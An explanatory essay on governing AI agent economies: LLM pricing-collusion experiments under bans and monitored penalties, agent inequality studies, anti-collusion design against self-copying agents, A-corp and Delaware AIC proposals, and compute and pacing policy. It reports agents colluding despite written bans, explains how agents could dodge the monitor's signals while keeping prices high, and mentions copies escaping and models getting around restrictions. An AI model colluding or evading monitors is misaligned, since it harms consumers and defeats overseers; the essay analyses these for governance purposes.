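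The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of the product it can make more cheaply and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. They can arrive at this without exchanging messages, because each can see what the other has been producing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three regimes:

- No rule. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
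- A written ban. The prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions.
- Monitoring with public penalties. A program watched for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by behaving competitively for a few rounds. Before each decision, both agents saw a notice of each firm's status.

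The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms in a market used either the same model or different ones, which gave six combinations. Each combination was run 15 times under every regime.

The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how unequally the firms divided the sales of each product. They compared both with the competitive outcome and gave each run a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A complete division of the market in the example above would score 4, because specialisation would be 267% above the competitive level and the threshold for a 4 is 150%.

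| Regime | Average score | Runs scoring 3 or 4 | Runs scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Monitoring with penalties | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

Penalties lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The ban's effect was inconsistent, lowering the score for a pair of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

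### Why the two rules worked differently

The written ban prohibited collusion but left it just as profitable. The ban also competed with an instruction to find the most profitable strategy and keep to it.

Penalties changed the payoff from collusion. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round, while a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs it 630. If a firm risks one such fine each round, collusion stops paying once the chance of the fine exceeds 56%. At the 75% rate, a 26% chance is enough. This is Becker's deterrence condition. The chance of punishment was high, with firms receiving at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 monitored runs. The program imposed 427 fines in all.

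Enforcement may not explain the whole difference, because the notices also reminded agents of the rule every round and advised them to make both products. No regime used these notices without fines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders and advice.

The collusion score also relies on signs that the program checks for, so agents could lower their scores by avoiding those signs while still keeping prices high. In the example, each firm could make 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The price would still be 70, as it was when they divided the market, and each firm would earn 1,550, more than under competition. The run would score 0 because the firms would be less specialised than competitive ones. The program also checks for firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, so it might detect this, but the score would not reflect it.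 Total profits fell by about 16% compared with having no rule, but that may partly reflect the fines, so it doesn't prove that customers paid less.

### What a market of two firms leaves out

The experiment made enforcement unusually easy. The program tracked every unit each firm made and could take a firm's profits directly. A firm couldn't move to another market or return under a new name, and neither firm could copy itself. The program needed no incentive to do its job. Human enforcers have rarely had all these advantages, and someone policing agents on the open internet would have few of them.

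Two firms are also too few to show how a larger market would behave. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two or three agents negotiating prices can't produce effects such as communities or opinions that spread through a population. A monitor that can follow two firms might miss a few colluding agents among thousands.

The result is still useful as a test of prompts, because a written ban that fails with only two agents and a clear definition of the offence is unlikely to be enough in a more complicated market. The success of the penalties is harder to generalise because the designers supplied the conditions that make penalties work.

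### Inequality with little outside structure

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built 24 small worlds, each with six agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and gave the agents no instructions about how to deal with one another. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, spent 3 a day plus a little more each time it called its model, and shut down permanently when it ran out. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth between 14 and 34 units. The agents could also talk, hold elections and give one another energy.

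In six worlds, an elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles. In six others, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and a program assigned the puzzles at random.

Both resources and authority became more concentrated when the leader had real power. Zhang and Shang measured inequality in energy and in access to work with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as inequality grows. On average, real power raised the coefficient by 0.149 for energy but only 0.020 for access to work. Leaders with real power also gave themselves more of the work. The most frequent winner held office about 55% of the time, compared with 45% when the office was powerless. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election and then gave all three puzzles to others.

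Powerful leaders also helped by reducing the number of days on which nobody received a puzzle and cutting the longest time any agent went without work from an average of 5.7 days to 4.2. Random assignment kept energy more equal among agents but left some without work for longer.

These worlds were too poor and short-lived to show whether agents would build lasting fortunes. Across all twelve worlds, the agents solved only 62 puzzles, and the average agent survived for 11 of the 25 days. The inequality partly reflected the gap between agents with a little energy and agents that had already shut down.

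In four further worlds, energy no longer affected survival. Agents made one transfer in total, compared with 41 across the matched worlds where energy mattered, but they kept competing for the power to assign puzzles. The longest exclusion from work grew by almost four days. A cap on stored wealth alone might therefore miss much of the power an agent gains by controlling who gets to work.

### Which anti-collusion methods survive copying

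None of these experiments let an agent escape a penalty by copying itself. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, consider how human methods of preventing collusion might work once agents can escape penalties this way. The methods they cover are sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design and governance.

Copying weakens sanctions because a developer could replace a banned "Model A" with a slightly altered "Model A.1" that has a clean record. Suspensions and bad reputations would matter only if they applied to every version of the model, for instance through a ledger like the one Zhu and Wang designed, or if the principal had to bear the consequences.

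Leniency for agents that confess is weakened most, because copies that share a goal have nothing to gain by betraying one another. Even separate agents might collude and take turns confessing if the reward for confessing were generous. Idowu and colleagues also suggest whistleblower agents, rewarded only for detecting collusion. This could work against a group of copies, because the whistleblower doesn't share their profits. But it might file false reports, and checking each one could be expensive.

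Some market designs also depend on colluders betraying one another. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly undercut the others, but an agent colluding with copies that share its goal has no reason to. Another proposal is to keep changing the names agents use with one another, so that rivals can't form stable partnerships. This would also hide which agents belong to the same lineage, unless an authority kept a private record.

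Findings conflict on whether using a mixture of models makes collusion harder. Idowu and colleagues cite one study in which it did, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that firms running on different models colluded about as much as firms running on the same one.

Monitoring works better than other rules when agents can copy themselves, if it tracks totals as well as individual accounts. If ten accounts together buy most of a scarce good, an enforcer can see this without knowing who controls them, but it can't tell whether they planned it. Keeping overseers separate from the agents they watch also remains useful, as long as the overseers aren't copies with the same goal.

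### Restraint built in by training

Training could make some of this enforcement unnecessary. An exact copy of a model has whatever restraint its developer trained into it, so a thousand copies wouldn't each need to learn it.

Some trained restraint carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then faced fictional dilemmas themselves in a test and almost never misbehaved. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but it didn't improve behaviour in separate audits. A model can therefore do well on the cases its developers anticipated without becoming more restrained in general.

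*Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, is less optimistic. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. But doing well in fictional dilemmas is weak evidence that an agent would respect a cap when exceeding it would make its principal richer.

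The principal's instructions can also change how restrained an agent is. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence telling them to act in their own interest. Deployed models have also sometimes found ways around their restrictions.

Copies of a model share these weaknesses as well as its restraint. An instruction that gets one copy to ignore a cap would probably work on many others. A principal who finds a model too restrained can also use a different one or retrain a model whose weights are public.

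## Proposals for property, taxes and size limits, and who would enforce them

The law might restrain agents when training doesn't. Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on what agents own, and propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run, so that someone is accountable for the harm agents do. The proposal doesn't set a cap on assets, but it would create a record of who owns them, which a cap would require.

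### How an A-corp would work

A person registers an A-corp and discloses that they own it. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once the register shows the new owner. The A-corp can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner then gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. These signatures serve as the A-corp's certificate. The law treats any act that carries one as the A-corp's own, whichever AI system signed it. If the manager lends the key to a careless assistant, the A-corp can't argue that the assistant exceeded its authority.

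The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers. In one example, an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank or shop checks each token against a public registry, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The shop doesn't need to learn the owner's name, but investigators can trace the owner.

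Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to their stake in the A-corp. Courts could hold owners liable for more if they gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing.

They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a transaction. So the law would eventually require agents to register before doing significant business, and require businesses to check that they had. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

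### The claim that property sorts agents into stable units

An agent needs money and compute whatever its goal is. A manager that gives full control to an AI with different goals could lose everything, and it couldn't sue to get the assets back because the law recognises only the key. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to be careful about sharing control. They imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and extend its powers only if it proved useful.

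Some managers will misjudge, and their A-corps will waste money on internal conflict until they can't pay for compute and stop running. The A-corps that survive should behave as if they had one stable set of goals, so a fine would affect their decisions. Nobody has to look inside the AI systems or decide how many there are.

Human firms offer some support for this, but they also show that a badly run company can last a long time if it has a profitable product. An A-corp with coherent goals will still break the law when the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

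The arrangement also discourages copying, because a new copy has no assets. If an A-corp holds 100 units and the manager gives a copy control of 40, the original has 60 left. A copy that escapes to another computer has nothing. Arbel and colleagues compare its weights to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone runs them. Sellers of compute would have good reason to refuse an unregistered customer that they couldn't sue. This protection fails if even one seller accepts such a customer, and it doesn't apply to someone who runs the copy on their own machines.

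### Copies that agree, and owners with many A-corps

Giving a copy 40 units is a sacrifice for an agent that wants to control the money itself, but not if both copies want the same thing done and don't care which of them does it. Arbel and colleagues accept that such copies would share control freely, and in their theory this is what holds an A-corp together.

A profitable A-corp can keep growing even though its copies still need compute. Suppose each copy costs 10 units a day to run and earns 12. An A-corp with 100 units can run ten copies on the first day and end the day with 120 units. If it reinvests everything and prices hold, it can run more than 1,100 copies after 26 days. Prices would probably fall well before then, as Hanson argued, but that limit depends on customers, and a large A-corp might find new markets.

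Several A-corps could also share a goal. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 30 units to that goal, the chance of getting caught is 20%, and the penalty is 300. A single A-corp with 1,000 units faces an expected loss of 60, so it obeys. If the 1,000 units are instead split equally among ten A-corps with the same goal, a court can take only 100 from the one that broke the rule. The expected loss falls to 20, which is less than the gain of 30, so the A-corp breaks the rule. A victim who lost 300 then recovers at most a third of it.

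Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents would multiply A-corps like this, because registering and funding each one costs money. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has to staff and manage its subsidiaries, and an AI system could do most of that work cheaply.

Human owners have split companies for this purpose with far less help. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, Carlton held shares in ten taxi companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs wanted Carlton to pay personally, but the state's highest court held that splitting up the business was not enough by itself to make him liable.

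Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studied the same problem for AI companies. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), requiring a minimum amount of capital for each company becomes ineffective when new companies cost almost nothing to create. Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all companies under common control. In the example above, the victim could then collect the full 300 from the ten A-corps together. The A-corp registry would make this much easier, since it lists owners. An owner could still register A-corps in other people's names, as Indian landowners did with fields.

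Zucca's second concern is that many companies will run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year. If their failures are independent, about ten will fail each year, and a fund that can cover 25 failures will nearly always be large enough. If one defect makes them all fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 failures. The average is still ten a year, but when the failures happen, the fund can cover only 25 of them.

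Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect that strikes once in 300 years falls outside that standard, so making it rarer wouldn't reduce the capital a developer needs. Zucca therefore proposes that developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models, and hold enough money to do so.

### Taxes, licences and equal endowments

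If A-corps succeed, they could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the profits from automation will go to someone, and without A-corps they may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Taxing AI systems might also do less damage than taxing workers, who may respond by working less.

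People also own the A-corps. An owner can take the profits out as dividends or wind the company up, so large A-corps may make their owners very rich before they make any AIs rich. A tax on A-corps would have to account for owners who split their holdings among several companies. Suppose the first 100 units of profit are untaxed and the rate above that is 50%. One A-corp that earns 1,000 pays 450, while ten that earn 100 each pay nothing. A flat tax of 45% would take 450 in both cases. An enforcer can therefore collect a flat tax without knowing which A-corps have the same owner, but a flat tax doesn't charge large holders a higher rate. Any tax that does has to combine the profits of each owner's A-corps first.

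Arbel and colleagues also suggest licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, which is the closest they come to a cap. An A-corp might, for example, need two years without a serious breach before it could hold more than a million dollars. The licences would give a small A-corp a reason to behave well, since misconduct would stop it from growing. An agent that planned to misbehave later would have the same reason to behave well at first. Regulators would also have to decide whether a copy inherits the record, because if it does, one good record could allow a thousand A-corps to grow large.

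*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) instead discusses markets in which agents bid for scarce resources on behalf of their users, and each user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, so nobody should end up preferring another person's bundle to their own.

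Since the currency goes to users, copying an agent doesn't bring in more of it. But the equality doesn't last if agents can save and trade. If two agents each start with 100 units, and the better one earns 2% a week while the other earns 1%, they have about 784 and 281 after two years. Issuing new currency for each auction would prevent this, as long as nobody could carry over what they had won or buy more currency with ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues call an economy with such barriers less "permeable" to the human one. Such a market might work for sharing out a company's computers or a city's charging points, but it can't limit what agents earn elsewhere.

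### Delaware's proposal and the states that refuse

Delaware is considering something close to an A-corp. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that in June 2026 a state committee proposed a testing ground for AI agents that run whole businesses. Each agent would operate through an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

According to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, an AIC under the draft has one member, either a person or another company. The member keeps limited liability only if the AIC has adequate capital, keeps a log of what its agent does and tells everyone it deals with that it is a supervised test entity. A contract binds the AIC only if its compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. An A-corp would be bound by its signature alone, which would better protect people who trade with it.

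An article in Fortune (2026) argues for the AIC on the same grounds as Arbel and colleagues, that a legal identity gives the courts a defined target. Jenkins (2026), a corporate lawyer, wonders why anyone would want to protect an AIC's owners from liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about the plan. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) explains that the AIC was still only a proposal in November. Legislators are likely to take it up in 2027.

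Other states have taken the opposite approach.

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Deny AI legal personhood | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then apparently stalled |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from owning property or leading a business | In a House committee in April 2026 |
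| Missouri, South Carolina and Washington | Would deny AI personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a survey in The Regulatory Review, covers most of these proposals. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill had already become law, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). By June he was looking for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes the Kentucky plan.

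Ohio's bill deals most directly with accumulation. It would stop AI systems from owning property, leading companies or bearing liability themselves, according to an official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Anything an agent gathered would therefore belong to a person or company, just as a Roman son's land belonged to his father unless the father had emancipated him.

Barring agents from owning property would settle who counts as the holder, but it wouldn't limit how much the holder could have. A billionaire could run a million agents and own everything they earned. An agent could also still control property that a person held in name only, although it would have no claim to the property if that person decided to keep it.

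Supporters of the bans mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a broader case in *The Rights Monster*, warning that even corporate rights for AI, of the kind Delaware is considering, could lead step by step to people losing control. They want AI systems to be under human control and registered, with their decisions in a form that a court can read. Arbel and colleagues also want registration, so the two sides mostly disagree about who should run the company.

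The Regulatory Review's article objects that none of the bans has an expiry date, although nobody knows what AI systems will be like in twenty years. Control is also possible without a ban. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law would permit a compulsory off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights, as long as the shutdown was reversible.

States may also undermine one another's rules. American states generally recognise companies from other states, so an AIC registered in Delaware might try to do business in Ohio. Delaware earns a lot from registering companies, and it abolished its time limit on trusts to attract business. If AICs prove popular, other states will have a similar reason to offer easier terms.

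### Limits on compute

A limit on property depends on honest registers, but every copy of an AI agent needs compute, even if no one has registered it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data or software because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

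Governments already use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the legislature has enacted the amendments the governor wanted.

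If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A project of that size is hard to hide, but under these laws a company can train a model of any size if it meets the reporting and safety duties.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would go much further. According to a critical article in *Reason* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law.

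Export controls legally restrict who can buy chips. In October 2022 the United States limited sales to China of chips that exceeded certain levels of both processing power and speed in exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded much as Florentines had to limits on fur. It made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise almost as powerful. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new rule.

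The government has since loosened the rule in return for money. In 2025 it blocked the H20, then agreed to allow sales if it received 15% of the revenue. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. Such payments give an enforcer a reason to grant more exceptions. English kings had a similar incentive when they banned gifts of land to monasteries and then sold licences for them.

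Smugglers also get chips past the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after their first sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, as PBS News reported. He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

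A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained powerful models. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let export controls cover remote access, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

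Cloud checks would be more useful against a large training run than against a large number of copies. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together, usually with one provider. Copies that do separate jobs can run far apart, so someone who wanted 10,000 of them could rent compute for 100 from each of 100 providers without looking unusual to any of them. The providers could only find the total by sharing customer records, which raises the same privacy problem as linking credentials across platforms.

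The providers also have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the world's compute, and they develop AI or own stakes in companies that do. They would lose sales by refusing customers, and a cap on compute would probably restrict them first. Export controls are meant to keep chips from rival countries, so they don't limit American companies' total compute. No law in force in the United States or the European Union caps how much compute one company can have.

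### Why governments might stop enforcing

Only governments can make banks, cloud providers and chip makers apply any of these limits. In the United States, the federal and state governments disagree about which of them should act. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, that states have passed their own laws, and that Trump has warned them not to. Even the governors who sign these laws acknowledge that the federal government could do more.

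*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic worry that governments may lose much of their reason to protect people from AI's growing power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because voters can remove a government and customers can leave a company, but also because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. A ruler who mistreats everyone risks strikes, lost tax revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire.

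AI could remove this dependence without any AI system rebelling. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government could come to rely on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and on machines for policing and defence. Companies with more money and better AI would then have more influence over laws and over what people read and watch, making these changes harder to reverse. Each decision can look sensible to whoever makes it. People would still have votes, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

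Oil-rich states are a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

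Governments also protect many people they don't need for work or war. Pensioners do well in most democracies, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from rules that other people still have the power to defend.

Arbel and colleagues answer this argument by saying that people will keep the power to vote, tax and regulate. That is true when the first A-corps appear, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will remain true in practice once AI does most of the work, and the answer doesn't address that doubt. The answer is a better argument for setting limits early, while officials still depend on people, than for waiting to see how large A-corps become.

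AI could also make people better at defending their interests. An agent could read every bill for a voter, spot clauses that would harm them and help them organise with others. Whether this protects them depends on who has the better agents. If a company can use a thousand times as much compute for lobbying as a citizens' group can, both may become more effective while the gap between them grows.

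### The argument over pacing in late 2026

Some AI companies now want a limit on speed. The September call for a slowdown led to the subscribers' lawsuit. Dario Amodei followed that call with a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require leading developers to assess their models' risks and accept testing by outside evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

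The waiting period would matter more as AI speeds up research. If a developer needs six months to build each new generation of models, a 75-day wait cuts generations per year from 2 to about 1.4. If it needs only 30 days, the wait cuts them from 12 to about 3.5. A developer might avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one, so the rule would have to measure progress since the last wait.

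Anthropic has begun to slow down unilaterally. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors haven't agreed to wait. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but it suggests that one company can do little alone.

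Critics attack the plan from both sides. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that suit itself. Guilds supported some sumptuary laws for that reason, and a large developer can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the power to block training would fall most heavily on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. On the other side, Sanders thinks the danger calls for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and he repeated this in the Senate in early December.

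Safety advocates had also criticised an earlier Anthropic bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the draft let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November outline seems to give the government more power, but how much will depend on the wording. Judge Mehta had found it hard to predict Google's future rivals, and a court would find it even harder to decide whether a catastrophe was imminent.

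Any American limit also raises the question of what China will do. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

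None of these announcements limits training or compute. An agreement that did would require each country to count the other's advanced chips and check what the largest groups of them were being used for. The United States has trouble tracking even the chips that its own companies sell, and China would have to admit inspectors to data centres that may also be used for military work.
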